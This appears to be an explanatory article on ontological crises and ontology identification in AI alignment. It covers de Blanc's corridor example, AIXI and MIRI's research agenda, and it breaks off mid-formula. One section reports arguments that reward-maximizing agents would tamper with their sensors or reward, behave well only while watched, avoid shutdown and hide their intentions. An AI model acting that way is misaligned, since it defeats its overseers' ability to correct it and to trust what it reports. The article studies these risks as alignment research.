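# Ontological crises, ontology identification and the later study of abstraction in AI alignment

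## Background: how an agent's goals depend on its model of the world

An agent faces an ontological crisis when its goal refers to things in its model of the world and it replaces that model with one in which those things no longer appear. The agent may predict its surroundings better than before and still have no way to tell which outcomes would serve its goal. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), Peter de Blanc described the problem for artificial agents and proposed a first, admittedly ad hoc, way to translate a goal from one model to the next. The problem belongs to AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. A closely related problem in the field, ontology identification, is to find the things in a given world-model that a goal refers to.

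### A thermostat with a theory of physics

De Blanc uses "agent" broadly, for any person or thing that acts to achieve a goal. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, gives a more formal definition, in which each cycle consists of the agent outputting an action and the environment sending back an input. The action may depend on everything that has happened so far.

To choose well, the agent has to predict what its actions will do, and it does this using an internal representation called a world-model. An ontology is the set of things and states that a world-model contains, such as atoms, corridor squares or people. A utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome, and the agent prefers outcomes with higher numbers.

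De Blanc's own illustration is an agent schooled in classical physics whose goal is to keep some region of space at a given temperature. Suppose the region is a room and the target is 20 °C. A state $s$ of the agent's world-model is a long list of atoms with a position and a velocity for each. Temperature is not on the list, but the agent can compute it, since in a simple gas it is proportional to the average kinetic energy of the atoms. So a programmer can write

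$$U(s) = -\,|T(s) - 20|,$$

where $T(s)$ is the temperature that follows from the atoms' motion in state $s$. The utility is zero when the room is exactly right and falls as the room drifts.

Then the agent learns quantum physics and adopts it because it predicts better. A state of the new world-model describes quantum fields and contains no list of atoms with definite positions and speeds. The function $U$ accepts only such lists, so it returns no number for a quantum state. The agent therefore cannot rank its options, even though the room has not changed.

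Physicists can define temperature in quantum theory, so a translation exists, but they rebuilt the concept deliberately, knowing what they wanted it for. The agent has only $U$, which doesn't specify how to translate it into a new model. The old terms can also match the new structures only roughly. In some quantum states it is unclear what counts as an atom, and the original goal doesn't determine how to treat those states.

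A programmer could avoid the problem by forbidding the agent to change its model, but de Blanc points out that an agent with a fixed ontology is not very powerful. A programmer can assign utilities by hand only in an ontology she understands, and she may not understand one that the agent has learned for itself. *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models* (Soares, 2015) argues that a theory of ideal reasoning should not assume present-day physics is final, since reality looked Newtonian to scientists of past centuries.

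### Solomonoff induction and AIXI

This work started from a formal theory that avoids the problem altogether. The first half of the theory is Solomonoff induction, an idealized method of prediction that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. The predictor sees a sequence of bits and must guess the next one. Its hypotheses are all the computer programs that print bits. It gives a program of length $n$ bits a starting weight of $2^{-n}$, so simpler explanations count for more. After each observation, it discards every program whose output doesn't match, then predicts the next bit by a weighted vote of the programs that remain.

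Suppose the sequence so far is 010101. The programs "alternate forever" and "alternate for six bits, then print only ones" both fit it. If the second program is ten bits longer, it has about a thousandth of the weight, so the predictor gives 0 the higher probability as the next bit. Solomonoff proved in 1978 that if the bits come from any computable probability distribution, the predictions converge to the true probabilities. No computer can carry out the method exactly.

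AIXI is Hutter's extension of this to an agent that acts. The hypotheses are now programs that take in the agent's actions and return its inputs, and each input has two parts, an ordinary observation and a number called the reward. In the simplest version, AIXI gives every plan $p$ for the cycles from now ($k$) to some horizon ($m$) the score

$$\sum_{q} 2^{-\ell(q)}\,(r_k + \dots + r_m),$$

where the sum runs over every environment program $q$ that agrees with the history so far, $\ell(q)$ is the length of $q$ in bits, and $r_k, \dots, r_m$ are the rewards that the plan would collect if $q$ were the true environment. AIXI then takes the first action of the best plan, observes the result and starts again.

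AIXI is uncomputable too. Hutter's bounded variant, which considers only programs of up to $l$ bits running for up to $t$ steps, needs on the order of $t \cdot 2^l$ computing time per cycle. AIXI is important as a definition. Shane Legg and Hutter proposed measuring an agent's intelligence by its expected reward across all computable environments, giving simpler ones more weight, and *From AGI to ASI* (2026) still presents AIXI as the upper bound on that measure.

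### Reward from the senses and goals about the world

AIXI constantly revises its model of physics, as some programs drop out and others gain weight in its predictions. It never has an ontological crisis, because its utility is a sum of numbers received through an input channel, and every hypothesis, whatever it contains, has to predict that channel. De Blanc notes that the set of possible input sequences is a fixed part of the agent's ontology.

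The goal for the room could be defined the same way, by giving the agent a reward of 1 whenever its thermometer reads 20 °C. This goal would carry over unchanged from a classical model to a quantum one, because both predict thermometer readings. But the agent could do just as well by putting the thermometer in a cup of lukewarm water and letting the room freeze.

Soares gives the example of an agent rewarded for smiling faces on its video input. The agent can put a photograph of smiling faces in front of the camera and make sure it stays there. He argues that punishing the agent for such attempts does not remove the incentive. A capable enough agent would behave well while people controlled the reward, but would look for a way to take that control from them.

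Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau put the point in symbols with what they called a delusion box, a device that lets an agent rewrite its own inputs. Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, sets out their argument, which he says falls short of a complete proof. Let the maximum reward be 1, let honest work earn an average of $r < 1$, and let $P$ be the probability that the agent gives to the box's existing. Using the box is then worth at least $P$. Leaving it alone is worth at most $rP + (1 - P)$. The box wins whenever

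$$P > \frac{1}{2 - r}.$$

If honest work earns 0.8, an agent that is more than about 83 per cent sure of the box will use it. Exploration can bring $P$ arbitrarily close to 1, so for any $r$ below 1 the agent will eventually use the box.

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes tampering with the information that goes into a reward function (the cup of water) from tampering with the function itself (editing the code that turns readings into reward). It also proposes agent designs in which neither kind of tampering helps the agent achieve its goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) adds that an agent that foresees a chance to tamper later has a reason now to avoid shutdown and hide its intentions. All of this concerns agents that maximize expected reward, which is true of AIXI by definition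 but is an assumption about trained systems.

The alternative is a goal about the world. Hibbard gives the example of his dogs, which he believes are resting in the kitchen. Without observing them, he judges from his mental model that they are reasonably happy. An agent built this way would compute utility from its model of the room, so it would gain nothing by fooling the thermometer as long as the model included the deception. But the designer has to write the goal before the agent has learned the model, so Hibbard has the designer supply specifications, such as descriptions or images, for the agent to match against structures in whatever model it learns. If nothing matches, the agent fails or keeps looking, which is the same problem the thermostat had with quantum physics.

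*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025), partly motivated by alignment, gives AIXI a richer class of utility functions by replacing the sum of rewards with a utility function on whole histories of actions and inputs. This does not by itself solve the problem, because a history is still a record of what went in and out of the agent. To express a preference about the room, someone has to supply a rule that infers the state of the room from the history, and that rule needs an ontology that includes rooms.

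### Decision theory and MIRI's programme

A textbook agent picks the action $a$ with the highest expected utility,

$$\sum_{s} P(s \mid a)\, U(s).$$

The ontological crisis is a problem with $U$. Decision theory, the study of which available action is best, is largely about how to define the other factor, "the probability of $s$ if the agent does $a$", especially for actions the agent will not take.

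*Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) considers a deterministic program in a deterministic world. The program will take exactly one action, so asking what would happen if it took another means asking about a world in which the program does something it does not in fact do. Suppose the program plays the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. An agent that holds its opponent's move fixed while it varies its own will conclude that it should defect. But the copy runs the same program and must make the same move, so the agent should compare joint cooperation with joint defection. Deciding which facts to hold fixed and which to vary is the problem of counterfactuals, which Soares and Fallenstein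 regard as unsolved.

Both authors worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that researches the safety of advanced AI. According to the EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* entry, Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. De Blanc wrote his paper for the institute while it still had that name. It became MIRI in January 2013. MIRI (2013) said it changed the name to avoid confusion with Singularity University, which had just bought the institute's annual conference, and that the new name also suited a shift toward technical research.

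That research became a programme in December 2014, when MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* announced an agenda and six supporting papers. MIRI named the agenda "Agent Foundations" in 2016 to distinguish it from a second one. The aim was to state precisely the problem that an advanced agent has to solve, before anybody built such an agent. MIRI compared this to Claude Shannon's work on chess, which described an ideal player in terms of game trees and backtracking. Shannon's description was not a practical program, but without those concepts it would have been hard to say why any practical program should work.

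The agenda lists four topics under reliable agent design: realistic world-models, which includes ontology identification; decision theory; logical uncertainty (reasoning without the time to work out all the consequences of what one knows); and Vingean reflection (reasoning about agents smarter than oneself). *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) later recast much of this around the embedded agent, which is part of the environment it acts on and has to make do with a model that fits inside that environment. In June 2024 MIRI, the programme's institutional home, announced that its Agent Foundations team would leave at the end of the month and carry on as independent researchers (MIRI, 2024).

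### The move to abstraction

From 2019 on, some alignment researchers focused instead on abstraction, which means discarding information about a system while keeping what is needed to predict chosen aspects of it. For example, the air in a room consists of something like $10^{27}$ molecules, but its temperature alone is enough to predict whether butter will melt there. John Wentworth, an independent researcher, proposed that a theory of abstraction was the key to the problems of embedded agents. *Abstraction 2020*, a collection of posts, describes its aim as a theory of abstraction suitable for embedded agency.

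In the 2022 AXRP interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, Wentworth says that people care about things like trees and windows and hardly at all about fluctuations of quantum fields. On his account, the inputs to a human's utility function are variables in that human's world-model. Those variables may not correspond to anything in the world or in another agent's model, but he hopes that they often do, because many kinds of agents may settle on roughly the same abstractions. If so, the thermostat's quantum model might well contain temperature, even if it has no list of atoms.

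The similarity to the 2011 problem doesn't show that the later work grew out of the earlier work, because people can arrive at the same question independently. In the same interview, Wentworth says that he, Scott Garrabrant of MIRI and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano were all working on "basically the same problem", and he calls this convergent evolution. Researchers can also use earlier terms to ask a different question. Continuity between the two bodies of work therefore has to be judged by several tests, which may give different answers.

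1. Does the later work ask the same question? The earlier question starts from a goal in one ontology and a world-model in another, and asks how to evaluate the second by the first. A result continues that work if it would help the thermostat agent decide what to do with its quantum model. A theory of how concepts form might be correct and still leave the agent stuck.
2. Does it meet the same obstacles? Old terms may have no exact counterpart in the new model, and the new model may be one that nobody designed or can read. Later work might run into these difficulties again, or it might adopt assumptions under which they cannot arise.
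3. Does it credit the earlier work? A citation in a list of related problems is weak evidence. It counts for more if an author takes over a definition, an example or an unsolved case and does something with it.
4. Does it give decision theory the same place? In MIRI's agenda, decision theory stands beside world-models as a separate thing to get right before anyone can trust an agent's design. Later researchers could keep it there, put it off until they have a theory of abstraction, or do without it.

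## 2011: translating a goal from one model of the world to another

The thermostat example can't be used to test a translation method, because nobody can write out a complete model of a room in atoms, let alone in quantum fields. De Blanc instead used models small enough that he could compute an answer. A programmer writes the first model by hand and assigns a utility to each of its states. The agent then switches to a second model, which it believes is more accurate, and a program has to produce a utility function for that model without further help from the programmer.

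De Blanc imagines that a real agent would have a probability distribution over many models, all from a family that the programmer can specify concisely. The program would translate the utility function into every model in the family before anyone turned the agent on. The paper covers only two models, an old one $O_0$ and a new one $O_1$.

### Finite state models

Each model has a finite set of hidden states, which the agent does not observe directly. At every time step the agent takes an action, the model moves to a state that depends on the action and the previous state, and the new state produces a sensor reading. Both the move and the reading can involve chance. The possible actions and readings are the same in both models, because de Blanc treats them as fixed facts about the agent's body.

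A few matrices describe such a model completely. Each action $x$ has a transition matrix $T^x$, whose column $j$ lists the probability of each next state when the agent takes $x$ in state $j$. There is also a single sensor matrix $A$, whose column $j$ lists the probability of each reading in state $j$.

De Blanc's example is an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can step left or right, and a step into an end wall leaves it where it is. It sees whether it is at the left end, at the right end or at neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. The matrix for stepping right has a column for each square the agent may start from:

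| $T_0^R$ | from square 1 | from square 2 | from square 3 | from square 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| to square 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| to square 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| to square 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| to square 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The sensor matrix has a column for each square the agent may be on:

| $A_0$ | on square 1 | on square 2 | on square 3 | on square 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| reading "left end" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
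| reading "neither" | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| reading "right end" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The second column of $T_0^R$ has its 1 in the third row, so a step right from the second square leads to the third. The second and third columns of $A_0$ are identical, so the agent cannot tell the two inner squares apart by looking.

Then the agent discovers that the corridor has five squares. The new matrices $T_1^L$, $T_1^R$ and $A_1$ follow the same pattern, with three inner squares that look alike.

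*Math for AI safety* (2026) still describes an agent this way, with a world-model built from hidden states and a transition rule, though it attaches utility to whole trajectories rather than single states. In both cases the transition rule gives a prediction for every action, including the ones the agent will not take. De Blanc therefore does not need to ask what a prediction about an untaken action means, a question decision theory struggles with.

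### A map from new states to old ones

De Blanc proposes a map $\phi$ that takes a new state and returns a probability distribution over old states, which the old utility function $U$ can evaluate. The utility of a new state is the probability-weighted average utility of the old states it maps to, which he writes as $U\circ\phi$. If the row vector $u$ lists the utilities of the old states, $u\phi$ lists the utilities of the new states.

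He sets three requirements for $\phi$:

1. It should depend only on the structure of the two models, and not on how anyone has labelled the states.
2. If the models are isomorphic, meaning that one is the other with its states renamed, $\phi$ should be an isomorphism too.
3. If the models are nearly isomorphic, $\phi$ should be nearly an isomorphism.

The second requirement seems to have no practical use, since an agent gains nothing by switching to a renamed copy of its own model, but it leads to the third. De Blanc argues that the third is relevant because both models should resemble the reality they describe, and therefore each other. This argument is convincing for the corridor but much less so for the physics example that motivated the paper. A classical and a quantum model can make the same predictions about thermometers although their states don't match even roughly one to one, so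 the third requirement gives no guidance for a change that large.

### Scoring the map

De Blanc borrows the idea of bisimulation from computer science, where it relates two systems that can imitate each other step by step. In *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes*, Ferns, Panangaden and Precup (2012) define exact bisimulation for models in which taking an action in a state brings a numerical reward. Two states are equivalent if every action brings the same reward in both and has the same probability of leading into each class of equivalent states. They consider this too strict because the probabilities in a model usually come from estimates, and a tiny change in one estimate can make two equivalent states inequivalent.

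The corridor shows how strict exact equivalence is, even with sensor readings in place of rewards. The number of steps from any square to the left end plus the number to the right end is three in the old model and four in the new one. An agent could detect this difference from any starting square, so no old square is exactly equivalent to any new one. A useful method therefore has to allow for partial matches.

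To do this, de Blanc introduces a second map, $\phi^{-1}$, from the old model's states to the new model's. Despite the notation, it need not be a true inverse. Translating a state from the new model into the old one with $\phi$, applying an action there with $T_0^x$, and translating the result back with $\phi^{-1}$ should give a result close to that of applying $T_1^x$ directly. The same should hold in the other direction, and the two models' sensor readings should also agree.

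He measures closeness by the Kullback-Leibler divergence. For a true distribution $P$ and an approximation $Q$, it is

$$D(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_i P_i\ln\frac{P_i}{Q_i}.$$

This is the average extra surprise of somebody who expects $Q$ when the truth is $P$. It is zero if the two agree and infinite if $Q$ rules out something that can happen. If only one outcome is possible, it reduces to $-\ln q$, where $q$ is the probability that $Q$ gives to that outcome. For whole matrices, de Blanc adds up the divergences of the columns. The program then looks for the two maps that minimize

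$$\sum_x D(T_1^x\,\|\,\phi^{-1}T_0^x\phi)+D(A_1\,\|\,A_0\phi)+\sum_x D(T_0^x\,\|\,\phi T_1^x\phi^{-1})+D(A_0\,\|\,A_1\phi^{-1}).$$

The sensor terms here follow the paper's prose. Its displayed formula has $\phi^{-1}A_0\phi$ and $\phi A_1\phi^{-1}$ instead, and the dimensions of those matrices don't match.

In a May 2011 thread titled *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems by Peter de Blanc* on LessWrong, a forum for discussing rationality and AI, one commenter asked why de Blanc had chosen this divergence. It is not symmetrical, and the commenter wondered whether that would make an AI behave erratically as it changed ontologies. The total score is symmetrical, however, because each model takes a turn as the truth, so exchanging the models and the maps only reorders the four parts. The order of $P$ and $Q$ within each part does matter, because reversing them would make the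 score infinite whenever a translated prediction put any probability on a square that the agent could not reach. De Blanc gives no argument for choosing this measure over others.

There are now better-understood ways to compare two models. Tao, Xu and You (2025), in *A Generalized Bisimulation Metric of State Similarity between Markov Decision Processes*, define the distance between a state $s$ in one model and a state $s'$ in another as

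$$d(s,s')=\max_a\big\{|R_1(s,a)-R_2(s',a)|+\gamma\,W_1(P_1,P_2;d)\big\}.$$

The first term is the difference in immediate reward for action $a$. The second compares the distributions over next states that the action produces from $s$ and $s'$. $W_1$ is the minimum average distance, measured by $d$, that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. The factor $\gamma$, below 1, discounts the future. The best achievable long-run rewards from $s$ and $s'$ provably differ by no more than $d(s,s')$, a guarantee that de Blanc's score lacks.

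The metric does not replace his method, because it requires the reward $R_2$ in the new model, which an agent in an ontological crisis lacks. Setting both rewards to zero doesn't help, since every distance is then zero. A designer who already knows the goal in each of two tasks can use the metric to judge how well a policy will carry over between them.

### The corridor, recomputed

De Blanc searched for the maps by hill climbing, which starts from random values and keeps making small changes that improve the score. The program found several local optima. The best result from 10 runs was this pair of maps:

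| $\phi$ | new 1 | new 2 | new 3 | new 4 | new 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| old 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| old 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| old 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| old 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

| $\phi^{-1}$ | old 1 | old 2 | old 3 | old 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| new 1 | 1 | 0.014 | 0.001 | 0 |
| new 2 | 0 | 0.715 | 0 | 0 |
| new 3 | 0 | 0.270 | 0.283 | 0 |
| new 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.715 | 0 |
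| new 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

$\phi$ maps the new end squares to the old end squares and the second and fourth squares to the old inner squares, and it splits the new middle square almost evenly between those two.

If the agent is on the second of the five squares and steps right, the new model predicts with certainty that it will land on the third. When the prediction goes through the old model, the second square becomes the old second square, the step leads to the old third square, and $\phi^{-1}$ gives that a 28.3 per cent chance of being the new third square and a 71.5 per cent chance of being the new fourth. The penalty for this column is $-\ln 0.283$, or about 1.26. The penalties for all the columns add up to about 6.9, whereas a perfect pair of maps would score 0. The search also stopped slightly short of the best answer, since moving the 0.014 in the second column of $\phi^{-1}$ down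 to the middle square improves the score a little.

De Blanc observes that $\phi\phi^{-1}$ and $\phi^{-1}\phi$ are both close to an identity matrix, so that the agent can translate a state there and back and nearly recover its initial information. Multiplying the printed maps gives

$$\phi\phi^{-1}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.014&0.001&0\\0&0.851&0.142&0\\0&0.134&0.855&0\\0&0&0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The paper has 0.137 in the top row where the corrected matrix has 0.001. That must be a mistake, since the column's probabilities would then add up to 1.136 instead of 1. The corrected matrix supports de Blanc's observation better than the printed one, with an old inner square coming back as itself about 85 per cent of the time.

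The other product does not support it. The middle column of $\phi^{-1}\phi$ is $(0.008,\,0.360,\,0.276,\,0.355,\,0)$, so an agent that starts on the new middle square, translates into the old model and translates back has only a 28 per cent chance of returning to it. The agent is more likely to end up on each neighbouring square than on the middle one. A longer search could not turn $\phi^{-1}\phi$ into the identity matrix. The diagonal entries of $\phi\phi^{-1}$ and $\phi^{-1}\phi$ always have the same sum, here 3.706. Because the old model has four states, $\phi\phi^{-1}$ has four diagonal entries, each at most 1, so the sum can never exceed 4. The diagonal of a five-by-five identity matrix sums to 5.

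The program translates the goal as intended. The goal of standing at the right end has utilities $u=(0,0,0,1)$, and $u\phi=(0,0,0,0,1)$, so the agent goes to the right end of the longer corridor. De Blanc thought this the most plausible answer. He would also accept the square next to it, because the corridor had turned out longer than expected, but he thought any other answer counterintuitive.

The agent could have reached this answer without translating its goal, though. The goal $(0,0,0,1)$ is identical to the bottom row of $A_0$, which gives the probability of the reading "right end". A programmer could have given the agent a utility of 1 whenever it saw that reading, and the goal would have stayed the same when the model changed, much as AIXI's reward does. Within the method, the requirement that $A_0\phi$ be close to $A_1$ determines the answer, and the transition matrices don't affect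 it.

### A goal that the sensors do not show

A harder goal is to stand on the third of the four squares. Because the second and third squares produce the same reading, no rule that looks only at the current reading can express it. The old utilities are $(0,0,1,0)$, and the same $\phi$ turns them into

$$u\phi=(0,\,0,\,0.496,\,1,\,0).$$

The agent now prefers the fourth square and gives the middle one about half as much utility. Whether that is right depends on why the programmer chose the old third square, which neither the old model nor her utility function recorded. That square was both two steps from the left end and one step from the right end, but in the longer corridor these are different places. If she chose it because there is a charging socket two steps from the left wall, the agent should stand on the new middle square, and $\phi$ has sent it to the wrong place. If she wanted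 the agent to leave one square free in front of a door on the right, the fourth square is correct.

The old squares never existed, so the 0.496 cannot be the probability that the middle square is "really" the old third square. An agent that maximizes expected utility will still act on the number. It will be nearly indifferent between standing on the middle square for certain and taking an even chance of the fourth square or nothing, even though nobody chose that preference.

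The first requirement, that labels are irrelevant, can cause a worse problem than this. Suppose a drawer holds either a gold coin or a silver one, and the agent can swap the coins but can never see which is inside. Its goal is to have gold in the drawer, and it is 90 per cent sure that gold is there now. The two states have identical readings, and each turns into the other under a swap, so a map that matches gold with gold and a map that matches gold with silver both score a perfect 0. With the second map, the agent will swap the coins and be 90 per cent sure that it has achieved its goal. Although the goal distinguishes the two states, de Blanc's method chooses $\phi$ from their structure alone.

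Colthurst (2013) raised a related objection. Suppose an agent on a line of ten positions, numbered 0 to 9, wants to get as far along as possible, so its utility is the number of its position. It then finds that the line really has a hundred positions. If $\phi$ maps each group of ten new positions to one old position, the translated utility is the same throughout a group, and the agent has no reason to move forward within it. Colthurst thinks the agent would want a smooth utility, such as a tenth of its position number.

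A commenter replied that $\phi$ returns probabilities, so the average can rise smoothly. In the corridor example, old utilities of 1, 2, 3 and 4 become 1, 2, 2.49, 3 and 4, with no flat stretch. The reply does not address Colthurst's more general point that many utility functions on the new states are compatible with the old one, so there must be some way to choose among them. He proposes a prior over utility functions, from which the agent picks the most probable one that agrees with the old utilities on average. The prior would express "meta-preferences", such as a preference for functions that are smooth, symmetrical or easy to compute. He adds that mathematics alone is not enough here and that the designer has to supply good meta-preferences. For example, an agent built to be cautious with one resource may discover another, and its old goal does not specify how cautious to be with the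 new one. A preference for smoothness would not settle the choice between the socket and the door either.

He also doubted that the agent should have to construct $\phi$ at all, because the evidence that leads a scientist to a new ontology usually shows how it connects to the old one. Special relativity, for example, changed which velocities are possible and also explained how to combine them. This is true of much of physics but less true of the corridor, where an agent that counts one square too many does not learn which of the five is extra.

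### Limits of the method

De Blanc said he meant only to open the subject. The method applies only to finite state models, and he acknowledged that the computation becomes intractable for large ones. A model of 30 yes-or-no facts has about a billion states, and each map between two such models would have about $10^{18}$ entries. He left others to handle continuous models, time steps of different lengths, new sensors or motors, and large ontologies with internal structure.

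De Blanc also suggested that researchers might drop the distinction his paper starts from, between uncertainty about which model is correct and uncertainty about which state the world is in. A programmer could instead write one large model, give utilities to only some of its states, and leave the agent to generalize to the rest. That would remove the need for a map between two models, but the programmer would still have to say how to extend the partial goal.

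The map $\phi$ also cannot express that a new state has no counterpart in the old model. Each of its columns must add up to 1, so every new state must correspond to some mixture of old ones. Pärnpuu's philosophy thesis, *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (2016), which credits de Blanc with the first definition of the problem, gives the example of an agent whose goal is to find somebody's sister when that person has no sister. A better model would contain no sister, but $\phi$ would still assign the old utilities to that model's states, and the agent would still search for something.

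Pärnpuu argues that the single name covers several problems of different difficulty. In some cases the new model describes the same environment in more or less detail, as when physicists replaced atoms with subatomic particles. In others the level of detail stays the same but the context changes, as when a gesture that is neutral in one culture is an insult in another. The corridor is an easy case of the first kind. *Ontological Crises*, a 2018 post on the Bayesian Investor blog, makes a similar complaint about the literature in general, that writers tend to choose examples in which it is fairly obvious how humans would want to resolve the crisis. Such examples make a method easy to check, but they leave open what it should do when people have no intuition about the answer.

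One commenter in the 2011 thread went further and called the search for specific algorithms "doomed or at least highly premature", because choosing and upgrading an ontology involves so many hard philosophical questions. The third square gives this view some support, since no improvement in the search or the score would reveal why the programmer picked that square.

### Ontological crises in humans

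De Blanc suggested turning to psychology to find out what cognitive algorithms humans use to reinterpret their values when their own ontologies change. Knowing these algorithms would help anyone building an agent to serve those values. Wei Dai (2012), in *Ontological Crisis in Humans*, doubted that humans necessarily have such algorithms.

Dai starts with a robot that collects spare change around its owner's house. Its model of the world contains everyday objects with shapes and colours, simple physics and some rough psychology for people and pets. A prankster replaces this model with modern particle physics. The utility function only accepts a list of objects, so it throws an error and the robot crashes. A crash is easy to notice, but LessWrong's *ontological crisis* entry warns that a change of ontology could also go undetected until something goes wrong. De Blanc's method would tend to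 fail undetected, since $\phi$ always returns a number.

According to Dai, human values resemble the robot's. People's everyday models treat the self, other people and "dumb matter" as basic kinds of things, and human preferences seem to be about these. Such a model represents somebody's pain as a tag attached to a person, but neither the tag nor the person is a basic entity in physics. Selfishness is easy in such a model because it only requires treating the object labelled "self" differently from the rest. To be selfish, an AI that modelled the world as particles would first need a detailed description of which particles it was.

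People who learn physics still function, and Dai's explanation is that they never translate their values into its terms. They keep their old ontology and their old values, and add a few rules for consulting physics when it helps with a prediction. He calls this rather clever, because it lets people use quantum mechanics without deciding which arrangements of particles amount to pain. He doubts it will keep working if people have very many copies of themselves, or merge into group minds with no clear boundaries between individuals.

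If Dai is right, studying humans would not yield the algorithm that de Blanc was hoping for. The obvious counterexample is a believer's loss of faith in God, which the same LessWrong entry describes as a clear case of a human ontological crisis, after which the person has to rebuild their preferences. Dai replies that this is a mild case, if it is one at all, because a world of gods, self, other people and matter is very similar to the same world without gods, and both are very different from a world of particles. His distinction matches the weakness in de Blanc's third requirement, since recovering from a small change is poor evidence that someone could recover from a large one.

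Dai also considers the possibility that no acceptable translation exists. Many people dislike arbitrariness in morality, so they would want a principled scheme, but evolution may have assembled the human model of the world too haphazardly for any such scheme to fit. Yet he ends with some hope that a single general algorithm for moving between ontologies might solve many ethical problems at once. One commenter thought the opposite problem more likely, that there would be too many acceptable translations, because requiring the robot to keep collecting change in its familiar surroundings rules out very few. The commenter is right at least about de Blanc's corridor, where the third square has two reasonable translations and the old goal fits both.

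## 2014–2015: ontology identification in MIRI's research agenda

De Blanc asked how an agent could transfer a goal from one model of the world to another. In MIRI's agenda, Soares and Fallenstein took up the more basic problem of ontology identification, which arises even when an agent has only one world-model. They needed an answer before they could state what problem an advanced agent has to solve.

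### Where the problem stood in the agenda

Soares and Fallenstein started from three challenges: building an agent that reliably pursues its goals, designing it to tolerate its programmers' mistakes, and giving it good goals. They split the first challenge into realistic world-models, decision theory, logical uncertainty and Vingean reflection, because it raised the most questions that researchers could work on right away. The other two challenges had one main topic each, corrigibility (designing agents that let people correct them) and value learning (designing agents that learn what to value).

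Realistic world-models came first in the list. This position does not seem to reflect urgency, and MIRI's *New report* announced the supporting paper on world-models only fifth of six, but the topic does come first logically. One can define how good an agent is by writing down a utility function and calculating how much utility to expect from running the agent. That calculation first requires deciding which worlds are possible, how much weight each one gets, and how to tell from a description of a world how well the agent has done in it.

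Soares and Fallenstein restated these gaps as formal problems. The table paraphrases their two problems about world-models and their central problem in decision theory.

| Problem | Given | To find |
|---|---|---|
| Naturalized induction | A learning algorithm that runs inside its environment | The environments that could contain it, a way to favour simpler ones, and a way to score the learner |
| Ontology identification | Goals stated in some ontology, and a world-model | The goals' ontology within the world-model, and the types of world-model in which this is possible |
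| Theory of counterfactuals | An agent, its environment and a set of preferences | A procedure that always picks out the agent's best available action |

The counterfactuals problem presupposes a set of preferences that already applies to the environment. Solving ontology identification would supply those preferences but would not help with comparing actions. The two problems are therefore complementary and overlap little, and a researcher could work on either one while assuming somebody else would solve the other.

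Some topics were further along than others. In decision theory, Soares and Fallenstein cited work by Mihály Bárász and colleagues on programs that read each other's source code. Some of these programs reliably cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, yet an opponent cannot exploit them. The only earlier work they cited on ontology identification was de Blanc's paper, which they used as evidence that an agent needs an explicit mechanism for handling a change of ontology.

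### Learning about a world that contains the learner

Naturalized induction is the problem of learning about a world that contains and computes the learner. In *Naturalized Induction*, Bensinger (2020) contrasts it with "Cartesian" induction, which assumes a strict boundary between a reasoner and its environment. Solomonoff induction is the standard example of the latter, since its predictor receives bits from a world it is not part of.

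Soares and Fallenstein took the problem from *Building Phenomenological Bridges* (Bensinger 2013), a LessWrong post that grew out of a Facebook discussion led by Eliezer Yudkowsky. Bensinger imagines an agent, Cai, that sees four patches of colour at a time. Cai believes it is the middle tile of a three-by-three grid, in which every tile is black, white or grey and changes according to fixed laws. It thinks the four patches show the tiles to its south, west, north and east, and that black normally looks cyan, white looks yellow and grey looks magenta.

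At one point the northern patch is cyan. Cai could conclude that the tile above it has turned black, but then it needs two laws of physics, each with an exception, to explain how tiles turn black and back again. Or it could conclude that the tile is grey and that grey tiles to the north happen to look cyan. Then it needs only one law, that neighbouring grey and white tiles swap shades. Both explanations fit everything Cai has seen, but they predict different colours later.

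Bensinger calls the rule that connects tiles to colours a bridge hypothesis. An agent needs one because its model describes tiles (or atoms, or quantum fields) and its data are colours, so it cannot compare the two directly. It also has to balance the complexity of the bridge against the complexity of the physics. If bridges can be arbitrarily complex, the agent can believe that the universe is a single apricot, with a separate rule connecting each atom to some experience. If they have to be very simple, it will conclude that the world consists of objects shaped just like its own sensations.

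A goal also needs a bridge, from its terms to the contents of the model, but wrong predictions may not reveal a mistake in this one. If Cai has the wrong bridge from tiles to colours, it will sooner or later predict the wrong colour and can correct itself. But the thermostat agent may attach "temperature" to the wrong quantity in its quantum model and still predict everything correctly. A full solution to naturalized induction would therefore leave ontology identification unsolved.

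### Three choices that define an induction problem

Cai is too simple to be a realistic learner, because a single black tile could not carry out Cai's computations. Soares tried to state the general problem by looking at what Solomonoff had to specify. On this account, an induction problem consists of a set of environments, a rule for scoring a learner in each, and a distribution that weights the environments.

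Solomonoff's environments are all the programs that print bits. Suppose that program $q$ prints the bits $b_1, b_2, \dots$ and that before each one the learner $A$ gives probability $p_t$ to the next bit's being a 1. Its score is

$$S_q(A)=\sum_t \big[\,b_t\ln p_t+(1-b_t)\ln(1-p_t)\,\big].$$

A learner that gives 90 per cent to the correct bit loses about 0.1, and one that gives it 10 per cent loses about 2.3. The overall score is then

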